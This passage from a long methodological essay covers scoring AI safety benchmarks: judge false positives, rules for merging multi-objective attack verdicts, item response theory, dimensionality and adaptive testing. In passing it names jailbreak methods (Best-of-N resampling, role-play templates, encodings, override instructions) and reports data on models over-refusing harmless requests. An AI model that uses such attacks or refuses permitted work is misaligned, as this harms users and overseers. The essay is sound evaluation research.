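Here α is the true success rate, not a parameter of the Beta distribution. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the proportion of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the proportion of failed attacks that it labels as successes. Their example of two equally unsafe systems with measured ASRs of 46% and 60% follows from this formula. With α at 0.5, a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 give 46%, while a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 give 60%.

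False positives matter most when the model is safe, because there are more failed attacks to misjudge. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will report an ASR of nearly 6%, and about five in six of the reported successes will be false.

The "any" rule makes this worse. Suppose a record has four objectives, the attacker achieves none of them, and the judge has a 5% false-positive rate on each, with independent errors. The chance that the judge correctly marks all four as failed is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so the other 18.5% of such records wrongly count as successful attacks. Under "share", the same judge would give an ASR of 5%.

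"All" has the opposite problem of understating the danger. The chance of four false positives in a row is about six in a million, but a judge that recognises 90% of real successes will recognise all four in a fully successful record only 66% of the time. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says that requiring a drug to show an effect on every one of several outcomes similarly lowers the risk of wrongly concluding that it works, but may raise the risk of missing a real benefit.

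Assuming a single false-positive rate for all objectives is also optimistic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer six yes/no questions about the same responses, including whether the response refused the request and whether it was safe. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For English responses to requests about violence, crime and similar harms, alpha was 0.90 on refusal and 0.60 on safety. For responses in areas such as financial advice and automated decisions, alpha on safety was −0.04, even though the judges agreed 74% of the time, because most of them called nearly everything safe and would often have agreed by chance.

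Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, so they could measure how often judges disagreed but not how often they were wrong. Still, judges that contradict each other can't all be right, and their error rates very likely differ from one kind of harm to another. Under the "any" rule, the hardest objective to judge can then cause most of the errors in the combined score. If a judge has a 1% false-positive rate on three objectives and 15% on a fourth, its average rate is 4.5%, but it will wrongly flag about 17.5% of harmless records if the errors are independent.

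Repeated attempts increase false positives too, and an attack can make far more attempts than a record has objectives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran several attacks on four open-weight models and had people check 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset of these responses, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. This is a hard test because the first judge had flagged every response in it as harmful. The four judges would presumably do better on ordinary refusals.

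One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the request usually counts as a success as soon as the judge flags one response. In the comparison the team highlights, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest score after the team multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the proportion of flagged responses that were really harmful).

Their remedy is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. The "any" formula then gives the chance that the attack worked at least once. If 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, that chance is 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five, and 92% with ten. In practice, it probably rises more slowly, because a judge that misreads one response to a request will often misread similar ones.

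### Partial credit

Testers can also choose a rule between the extremes, as the Vietnamese exam does with a fixed scale. A candidate who judges one, two, three or four statements correctly in a group of four gets 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. Over two groups, a candidate who judges four statements correctly in one and two in the other earns 1.25 points, while a candidate who judges three correctly in each earns 1.00. Proportional marking would give both 1.50. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* reports that the official scale moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of human candidates on the 2025 history exam.

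If we count safe responses instead of correct statements, this scale falls between "share" and "any". It penalises the first failure in a record more than proportional scoring would, but it still distinguishes one failure from four. A developer might want that if the first harmful answer in a conversation causes most of the harm. The numbers on the scale are a policy choice, and readers need them to interpret the score.

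Another option is to keep the number of safe responses as it is and fit a statistical model to it. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, developed one for test questions with more than two possible scores. His partial credit model extends the Rasch model, which is the two-parameter item response model with every item's discrimination set to 1. Let X be the number of objectives in a record that the model handles safely. Then, for each pair of neighbouring scores,

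P(X = x, given that X is x or x − 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δₓ)))

θ is again the model's level of safety. Each δₓ is a threshold, the value of θ at which scores of x and x − 1 are equally likely.

For a record with three objectives and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, and a model with θ = 1, the differences θ − δₓ are 2, 1 and 0. Their running totals, starting from 0, are 0, 2, 3 and 3 for scores of zero to three, and the probabilities of those scores are proportional to e⁰, e², e³ and e³. So the model handles no objective safely in 2% of such records, one in 15%, two in 41% and all three in 41%. These probabilities give an ASR of 59% under "any", 2% under "all" and 26% under "share". An analyst who fits this model doesn't have to pick a scoring rule first, and readers with different questions can use the same fit.

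The partial credit model also suits multi-objective records because it can describe the sum of several yes/no outcomes even when those outcomes influence one another, as Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) proved in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*. The model's thresholds account for these links. For a record with six objectives, describing every possible link would take 63 parameters, while the partial credit model needs six thresholds. The proof requires different records to be independent of one another once θ is known.

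The threshold for a step can change even when the step's difficulty does not, so thresholds should not be read as the difficulty of successive steps in a task. Verhelst and Verstralen show this with a three-step maths problem in which they replace the third step with a much harder one. Students who used to finish the problem now get stuck after step two, so scores of two become more common, and the chance of scoring two rather than one rises from 25% to 50%. This moves the second threshold although the second step is the same. For agent benchmarks such as AgentHarm, where a task has several stages, a better choice is a model that treats each step as a separate question, which arises only if the agent has completed the previous one.

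Masters' version may also be too simple for safety data because it gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera's team rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks they examined. Related models, such as the graded response model, let discrimination vary. With only two possible scores, the graded response model reduces to the two-parameter model. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to study how judges rate answers on a scale with several points.

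A count of safe responses still doesn't show which objectives succeeded. If a record has three objectives, including a rude poem and help with a weapon, it scores two out of three whether the attacker got only the poem or only the help with the weapon. A tester who wants to tell these cases apart has to keep the separate verdicts.

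## Dimensionality: whether one number can stand for safety

A test is *unidimensional* if a single latent trait explains the pattern of answers, apart from chance, and *multidimensional* if it takes two or more traits to explain it. When a dataset covers several kinds of harm and one trait governs how models respond, the safer of two models is safer on every kind of request, and one number is enough to identify it. If several traits govern the responses, which model scores as safer can depend on how many requests of each kind the dataset contains.

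### How the mix of harms changes the ranking

Suppose requests for harm type X succeed against model A 10% of the time and requests for type Y succeed 50% of the time, while both types succeed against model B 30% of the time. If w is the share of X requests in the dataset, model A's overall ASR is 0.1w + 0.5(1 − w), and model B's is 0.3 for any w.

| Mix of X and Y | ASR of model A | ASR of model B | Looks safer |
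|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Model A |
| 50/50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| 20/80 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Model B |

A single trait could not produce these results. In the two-parameter model, if every item has positive discrimination, a model with a higher θ is more likely to respond safely to every item. Model A would therefore need both a higher θ to do better on X and a lower θ to do worse on Y. With only one trait, changing the mix of items could change the models' rates without reversing their ranking.

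If X and Y have separate records, readers can choose how to weight the two published rates. A company whose users mostly attempt X can weight them 80/20 and prefer model A. Merging the verdicts removes that option. Suppose each record pairs one X objective with one Y objective, and the tester reports only whether at least one succeeded. If the objectives succeed independently, the ASR is 55% for model A and 51% for model B. Readers can't recover model A's separate rates of 10% and 50% from the 55%, because a model that complied with a third of the requests of each type would score almost the same.

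Publishing the "all succeeded" rate as well doesn't help much, because the "any" and "all" rates always add up to the sum of the two objectives' own rates (0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 for model A). Readers can halve that sum to get the 50/50 average of 30%, but they can't tell which type of harmful request succeeds more often. If the tester had kept the verdict for each objective, readers could reweight the two rates, although each rate would describe requests made alongside another harmful request.

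### Items that reflect one trait, and items that reflect several

Psychometricians call a test *between-item* multidimensional if it covers several traits but each item reflects only one. In a *within-item* multidimensional test, some items reflect two or more traits. The distinction goes back to Adams, Wilson and Wang, who extended the Rasch model to several traits in *The multidimensional random coefficients multinomial logit model*.

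*Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)* gives a between-item example, a bank of 194 health questions in four areas. A question about climbing five steps counts only towards physical function, and a question about pushing oneself to get things done counts only towards fatigue. Tired patients may well find stairs hard too, but the statistical model accounts for this with a correlation between the two traits, so no question has to measure both.

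A test with separate records for fraud and harassment is between-item, at least by design. A record that pursues both objectives but receives one verdict is within-item, because an "unsafe" verdict may reflect weak resistance to fraud, to harassment or to both. If the judge scores the two objectives separately, each verdict is its own item and the test is between-item again, though the two items share a conversation.

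The number of objectives in a record doesn't determine how many traits it measures. Phishing emails aimed at customers of two different banks are separate objectives, but a model that resists one will probably resist the other, so combining them in one record wouldn't mix traits. A single objective can also draw on two traits. *HarmBench* includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that the outcome of these requests depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that never memorised the text can pass such an item even if it has no inclination to refuse.

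### Compensatory and noncompensatory models

If an item reflects two traits, strength on one may or may not make up for weakness on the other. In a *compensatory* model it does. McKinley and Reckase (1983), in *An Application of a Multidimensional Extension of the Two-Parameter Logistic Latent Trait Model*, extended the two-parameter model by adding the traits together. For two traits their formula is

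P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels on the two traits, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discrimination on each, and d sets how easy the item is overall. Only the weighted sum matters, so a high level on one trait can make up for a low level on the other.

In a *noncompensatory* model the traits are separate hurdles, and the chances of clearing them multiply. Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, give this version, which they credit to Sympson and Embretson. Without its allowance for guessing, it is

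P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))

The item now has a difficulty on each trait, b₁ and b₂. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so the weaker trait sets an upper limit on the result.

For example, when every discrimination is 1 and d, b₁ and b₂ are 0, a lopsided model with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −1 has a 95% chance of resisting the first objective and a 27% chance of resisting the second. An even model with θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 has a 73% chance of resisting each.

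| How the traits combine | Lopsided model, P(safe) | Even model, P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory sum | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Noncompensatory product | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Resisting either objective is enough | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Under the "any succeeded" rule, the model has to resist both objectives, so the product applies as long as the two outcomes are independent once the traits are known. Under the "all succeeded" rule, the last row of the table applies. One strong trait is enough in that case, and the lopsided model scores slightly better.

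The result depends on both the scoring rule and whether the model treats the objectives separately. If a blatant request for X leads the model to refuse the entire message, its strength on X also protects it against Y. This compensation can happen even when the tester scores by "any succeeded".

It would be hard to tell from merged verdicts which of these was happening. Spray and colleagues simulated a 20-item test with two traits and matched the compensatory and noncompensatory models so that each item was equally hard under both. Reliably telling the two sets of total scores apart took at least 1,678 test-takers per model when the traits were uncorrelated, and 15,311 when their correlation was 0.75. Even an ideal observer, shown responses to a single item, would name the right model at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The safety studies discussed below have between 18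 and 134 test-takers, so a tester who wants to know how objectives interact should keep the separate verdicts rather than try to infer the interaction from merged ones. Spray and colleagues found signs that the two models would differ more if the traits were negatively correlated. They considered negative correlations unlikely in ordinary testing, but these do occur among safety benchmarks.

### Counting the traits behind eight benchmarks

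Researchers usually estimate the number of traits with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small set of dimensions, or factors, that can account for the correlations among scores. Each dimension has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. McKinley and Reckase simulated 1,000 test-takers answering 50 items. The two largest eigenvalues were 6.54 and 1.34 when they built in one trait. With three traits, the four largest were 9.12, 4.51, 3.81 and 1.03, with the sharp drop after the third. Real data seldom show such a clear drop.

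Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the eight safety benchmarks in their study. Five test whether models refuse harmful requests. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully; and Health-ORSC, which the researchers class as a test of contextual harm. They estimated θ separately on each benchmark for the 134 language models with a valid verdict on every retained item, then analysed the correlations among the eight sets of estimates.

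One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32, where 0.06 or less counts as a close fit. The study adopted three factors, named after the benchmarks that define them.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | *HarmBench*, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Language models |
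| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier or similarity score |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

The last column of the table shows that the factors line up exactly with the type of judge, so part of the separation may come from how the benchmarks score responses rather than how models behave. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither groups with HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries, not validated traits.

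The finding on over-refusal is more reliable, because the benchmarks involved all use language models as judges. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

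Giving each language model one score per benchmark could distort the analysis if some items within a benchmark reflect more than one trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models directly to 5,055 items, allowed every item to reflect every trait, and checked the predictions on language models they had held out. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a statistical model predicts the data, by 14,718. A third added 6,794 and a fourth only 2,286. Both methods therefore reject a single trait. Two traits did better on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, three did better on some of the other tests, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between them.

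Negative correlations also make a ranking based on an average of benchmarks harder to reproduce from a few items. When HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard are each scored so that higher is better, the average correlation among the three pairs is −0.18, and a bad result on one often partly offsets a good result on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked models on this average using 25 well-chosen items, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores rose with refusal, the average correlation between benchmarks became 0.78, and the correlation between the short and full rankings rose to 0.96. For an average of all eight benchmarks, the same reversal raised the correlation between rankings from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items, a larger gain than any of their item-selection methods achieved.

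The reversed average gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model could get the top score by refusing everything. It measures strictness well, but not what most developers want. Statistical analysis can show which scores belong together, but someone still has to decide whether high or low scores are better.

All of this concerns whole benchmarks, at least two of which don't test compliance with harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test models on the same objectives in both separate and merged records, so their results don't directly measure what is lost by merging.

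### Inside a single benchmark

A dataset limited to harmful requests might still be unidimensional. Stewart and colleagues tested this on *HarmBench*, using published results for 81 models on 398 items. They fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best one-trait model had an average log-loss of 0.322, and a three-trait model had 0.258 (lower is better). This means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from 72% to 77%.

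The three traits correspond to plain harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. A version with seven traits, one for each category of harm, predicted only slightly better (0.255). Sorting items by what they ask the model to do worked almost as well as sorting them by harm, so testers' harm categories may not be the underlying traits. Resistance to plain requests and resistance to contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785. Resistance to copyright requests was less correlated with these two, at 0.45 and 0.60.

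Copyright items differ from the rest, so Stewart and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The two-trait model still predicted better than the one-trait model in all five trials, but the gap in log-loss shrank to 0.015 (0.278 against 0.293). Even this gap may overstate the benefit of a second trait, because the one-trait model in this comparison was the two-parameter version, which had done much worse on the full dataset than a simpler one-trait model (0.470 against 0.330).

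They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall level of refusal. By their main test, the two groups still differed on 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item still differed. Combining several kinds of request into one score can thus create an apparent difference between developers, although the separate matching could also have hidden some real differences.

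In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in 18 categories and ten languages, and collected ten responses to each request. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the cut-off of 3 they had set for treating safety as one trait. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

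The two studies disagree less than it seems. In a long test split evenly between two traits with correlation r, and with items of similar quality, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is roughly (1 + r) / (1 − r). For the correlation of 0.785 that Stewart and colleagues found, this is 8.3. Two distinct but closely related traits could therefore produce a ratio of 7.37, and a cut-off of 3 would count two traits as one even if their correlation were only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that one dimension dominates in MultiJail, but this does not rule out a second. Their 61 configurations also come from just 16 base models run at different settings, so they are far from independent.

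### What a single score can support

The best argument for one number is that a ranking may need only a dominant factor. People who design tests for humans don't insist on perfect unidimensionality. *Using item response theory to enrich and expand the PROMIS®* describes a fatigue questionnaire for children whose developers accepted it as close enough when a general factor accounted for 80% of the variance that the items shared. In capability testing, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 language models. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest this is because all these models learned by predicting internet text. The 47% figure for safety benchmarks isn't directly comparable, but it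 is much lower than 75%, and the capability benchmarks all load on their factor in the same direction.

Noise can also make one trait look like several. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with a single underlying trait and found that the first dimension captured 24% of the variance with one response per request and 73% with ten. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item, which is a fair reason to doubt small extra factors in their item-level analysis. But random noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't explain a correlation of −0.77.

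Spagliardi and colleagues found that, within each of their six benchmarks, a one-trait model ranked language models almost exactly as the average score did, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is good evidence that the one-trait model can be used to rank language models on a given benchmark, but weak evidence that only one trait exists, because the one-trait score and the average summarise the same responses. At a 50/50 mix, models A and B from the earlier example would get similar scores on both.

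A dominant factor is therefore useful for ranking models that are far apart, but much less useful for ranking close ones or supporting claims about a particular harm. If two traits are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.785, about 21% of randomly chosen pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on the two traits.

Where the common factor is weak, models' ranking can depend on the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) and the second-worst on InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection (0.32). On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in stored logs, it recognised only 4% of the harmless logs as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect limited capability, since a small model can attempt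 a harmful task and fail.

Wang and colleagues avoid claiming that the three benchmarks measure separate traits, because 18 models are too few to show it. They had already seen an apparent trade-off disappear as they added models. The correlation between the share of harmless logs recognised on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 across their first seven models and +0.02 across all 18.

A single score can also be defended without assuming that it measures a trait. A consumer price index combines rent, bread and bus fares, which don't all rise together, and it is useful because its weights reflect what households buy. A safety index could likewise weight each harm by how often attackers seek it or how bad it would be. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that this is sometimes enough. Such an index can be used to compare models for a stated purpose,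 with a fixed mix and published weights, but it doesn't measure a model's level of resistance or show that the model with the better index is safer on any particular kind of harm.

Neither defence justifies merging verdicts within a record, because merging fixes the weights when someone writes the record, usually before anyone has thought about what the weights should be.

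## Calibrating difficulty

The mix of harms in a dataset can change which model looks safer. The mix of easy and hard items can do the same when testers compare models across datasets. An easy item is a weak attack that most models resist, and a hard item is a strong one. In the table, every item has a discrimination of 1, and difficulty is −1 for easy items and 1 for hard items. Model D is safer than model C.

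| Model | ASR on easy items | ASR on hard items | ASR if 80% of items are easy | ASR if 20% of items are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (θ = 0) | 27% | 73% | 36% | 64% |
| D (θ = 1) | 12% | 50% | 20% | 42% |

Model D does better on both datasets. But if one lab tests model C on the mostly easy dataset and another tests model D on the mostly hard one, the published rates are 36% for C and 42% for D, and C looks safer even though it is less safe.

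If a tester doubles the size of a dataset by adding very easy items, meaning requests that every model refuses, every model's ASR falls by half.

Real attacks also differ in strength, though by less than the items in this example. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks built on role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average. Attacks using unusual encodings, direct override instructions or small perturbations drew them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

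*Calibration* means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from the responses of many models, in order to account for both when scoring a model.

### Estimating item properties from a table of responses

Calibration uses a table with one row per model and one column per item, where 1 marks a safe response and 0 an unsafe one. The proportion of 1s in a column roughly shows how difficult the item is. The item's discrimination depends on which models produced the 1s. An item discriminates sharply if the safer half of the models all responded safely and the other half all failed, and hardly at all if the 1s are scattered among safe and unsafe models alike.

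This seems circular, because the analyst needs θ to estimate the item properties and the item properties to estimate θ. One way out is to search for the values of everything at once that make the observed table most probable. The trouble is that each additional model brings its own unknown θ, so errors in the item estimates don't vanish as the number of models grows, as *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use *marginal* maximum likelihood instead, which averages over the possible values of θ:

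L = Πₘ ∫ Πⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xₘⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xₘⱼ) φ(θ) dθ

Here xₘⱼ is the response of model m to item j, Pⱼ(θ) is the two-parameter curve for that item, and φ is the standard normal distribution, which θ is assumed to follow across models. The analyst picks the item properties that maximise L, then estimates each model's θ with those properties held fixed.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that adding the same constant to every θ and every b changes no prediction, and that adjusting discrimination can offset any rescaling. Analysts usually set the average θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation safer than the average model in that calibration, so values from separate calibrations aren't comparable unless the calibrations share some items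 or models.

Items on which every model responds the same way have no finite difficulty, so analysts drop them. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of their 20,986 items for this reason, and a large share of those tested safety. Such items can't help rank the models tested, but they still count in a raw ASR.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. If the strongest models keep missing the answer labeled correct, the two-parameter model estimates that the item is very hard or discriminates poorly. Safety datasets are prone to this problem because some requests labeled harmful are benign. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the 315 prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. Native speakers separately noted that a prompt asking how to protect a credit card from criminals seemed benign.

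### Calibrating with few models

Psychometricians typically calibrate human tests on thousands of people. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses 1,000 models for a general knowledge benchmark, but the safety calibrations use between 29 and 192. With so few models, some items will perfectly separate the safer models from the rest by chance. The best-fitting curve for such an item is a vertical step, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

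Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random into two halves, calibrated the items separately on each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, because selecting the highest estimates favors items whose estimates were inflated by chance.

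The team then added *priors*, which pull extreme estimates towards plausible values unless the data strongly support the extremes. The items now kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but the remaining loss still matters because an item's expected information depends on the square of its discrimination, so keeping 76% of the discrimination keeps only about 58% of the information.

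### Scores on a common scale

Once the items are calibrated, a tester can estimate θ for a new model from any subset of them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) holds the item properties fixed and finds the θ that makes the new model's responses most probable, with a prior to keep the estimate from becoming extreme. Models can then answer different items and still receive comparable scores.

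A θ of 0 best explains model C's ASR of 36% on the mostly easy dataset, and a θ of 1 best explains model D's ASR of 42% on the mostly hard one. Calibration therefore ranks the two models correctly, whereas their raw rates reverse the order.

The method assumes that each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for the new model as for the models used in calibration. It also assumes that the item itself stays the same each time it is used, which becomes a problem when testers merge objectives.

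### What merging does to an item

Suppose two items each have a = 1 and b = 0, and their results are independent once θ is known. A model responds safely to each with probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). If a tester merges them into one record and calls it safe only when both responses are safe, the probability of a safe record is

Q = P²

A model with θ = 0 has a 50% chance of handling each item safely but only a 25% chance of handling both items in the record safely. For an even chance on the record, P² must be 0.5, so the chance on each item, P, must be about 0.707, which requires a θ of ln(0.707/0.293), or about 0.88. The record is therefore harder than either item, though neither request has changed. With three such items in a record, an even chance requires a θ of 1.35, and with five it requires 1.91.

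The new curve isn't logistic either. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of a safe response rise at a constant rate as θ increases, and that rate is the discrimination. For the merged record, the log-odds are

ln(Q / (1 − Q)) = θ + ln(P / (1 + P))

and they rise at a rate of 2 / (1 + P). This is close to 2 for very unsafe models and close to 1 for very safe ones. An analyst who fits the two-parameter model to merged records will therefore get a different discrimination depending on which models took the test, even if the original items behaved perfectly.

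Merging also discards information. *Fisher information* measures how precisely a response pins down θ. For any item scored 0 or 1, it is

I(θ) = P′(θ)² / (P(θ)(1 − P(θ)))

where P′ is the slope of the curve. The numerator is large when a small change in θ makes a big difference to the probability, and the denominator is the random variation in the response. For a two-parameter item, the slope is aP(1 − P), so the formula simplifies to a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when θ = b, where it equals a²/4. The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

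At θ = 0, each of the two items gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of information, so scoring them separately gives 0.50. For the merged record, Q is 0.25 and its slope, 2P × P(1 − P), is also 0.25. The information is therefore 0.25² / (0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.33, which is a third less than separate scoring gives. To reach a standard error of 0.3 at this level of θ, a tester needs 45 objectives if they are scored separately, or 68 if they are merged into 34 records.

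The loss depends heavily on how safe the model is and on the scoring rule:

| θ | Two verdicts kept | Merged, "any succeeded" | Merged, "all succeeded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

For a very safe model, the "any succeeded" rule loses little information, because two failures in one record are so rare that an unsafe verdict almost always means exactly one failure. The "all succeeded" rule loses most of the information because it counts every record with a single failure as safe.

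At θ = 0, a merged record provides more information than one single-objective record (0.33 against 0.25), so merging may appeal to a tester who pays for each conversation. Keeping both verdicts gives 0.50 from the same conversation, if the two results are independent given θ. It also preserves which objective failed.

### Choosing the most informative items

If some items are much more informative than others, testers can use fewer items. In *adaptive testing*, a program gives the model the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate, and repeats. Hofmann and colleagues developed a version for tracking models during training, and Spagliardi and colleagues applied it to six safety benchmarks. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they calibrated the items on some models and ranked ten others.

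The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed before its ranking of those ten models correlated at 0.90 or higher with the full benchmark's ranking. The spread is the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Spread of discrimination | Items needed | Correlation with that many random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
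| Anthropic attacks | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | Over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test saved 99.9% of the items, and a short test that gave every model the same items saved 99.8%. On the Anthropic attacks, SimpleSafetyTests and WMDP, adaptive testing saved between 80% and 95%. On HarmBench, it was no better than random selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing helped when tests were very short, but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test hadn't reached 0.90 with 3,000.

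Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most where discrimination varies most, because a few highly discriminating items can then provide most of the information. The results fit this only loosely, since SimpleSafetyTests has the smallest spread in discrimination and still shows a clear benefit.

The measured spread may be unreliable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted two-parameter models to 53 sets of maths and knowledge questions in two ways. The discriminations from variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues also used, had an average correlation of only 0.13 with those from a more direct method. The settings weren't identical, and the items that Spagliardi's team chose did work on new models for four of the benchmarks, so their discriminations can't be mere noise. But the exact discrimination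 values are less trustworthy than the savings.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive item selection helped mainly in very short tests. With about ten items, it estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. With 25 items the advantage shrank to 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Their HarmBench result looks more favourable than Spagliardi's, but the two studies used different models, and theirs measured error in the score while Spagliardi's measured rank correlation.

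They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. The error was clearly lower than with random selection for refusal strictness (0.047 against 0.062), but barely lower for contextual harm (0.065 against 0.067).

Two rankings can have a correlation of 0.90 and still order many neighboring models differently. If the first of ten models swaps with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Short tests are good for frequent checks during development, but they can't determine which of two similar models is safer.

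They also leave out items that almost every model handles safely, because those items rarely help with ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues removed nearly constant items before building their fixed tests. If a new model complied with a request that every earlier model had refused, the developer would badly want to know, but the short test would miss it because that request had been left out.

### How precise estimates are near the ceiling

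Many models now refuse nearly everything in the older datasets. On the Anthropic attacks, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, yet their estimated θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can separate models that look almost equally safe by their raw scores. They note that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units in θ.

Much of this separation comes from the scale rather than from new evidence. Out of 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses and 0.999 means one, so the raw counts already show that these models differ. Converting the two scores to log-odds, without any item calibration, gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8 units. IRT also uses information about which items a model failed, but its rankings on each of the six benchmarks were almost the same as those from raw scores.

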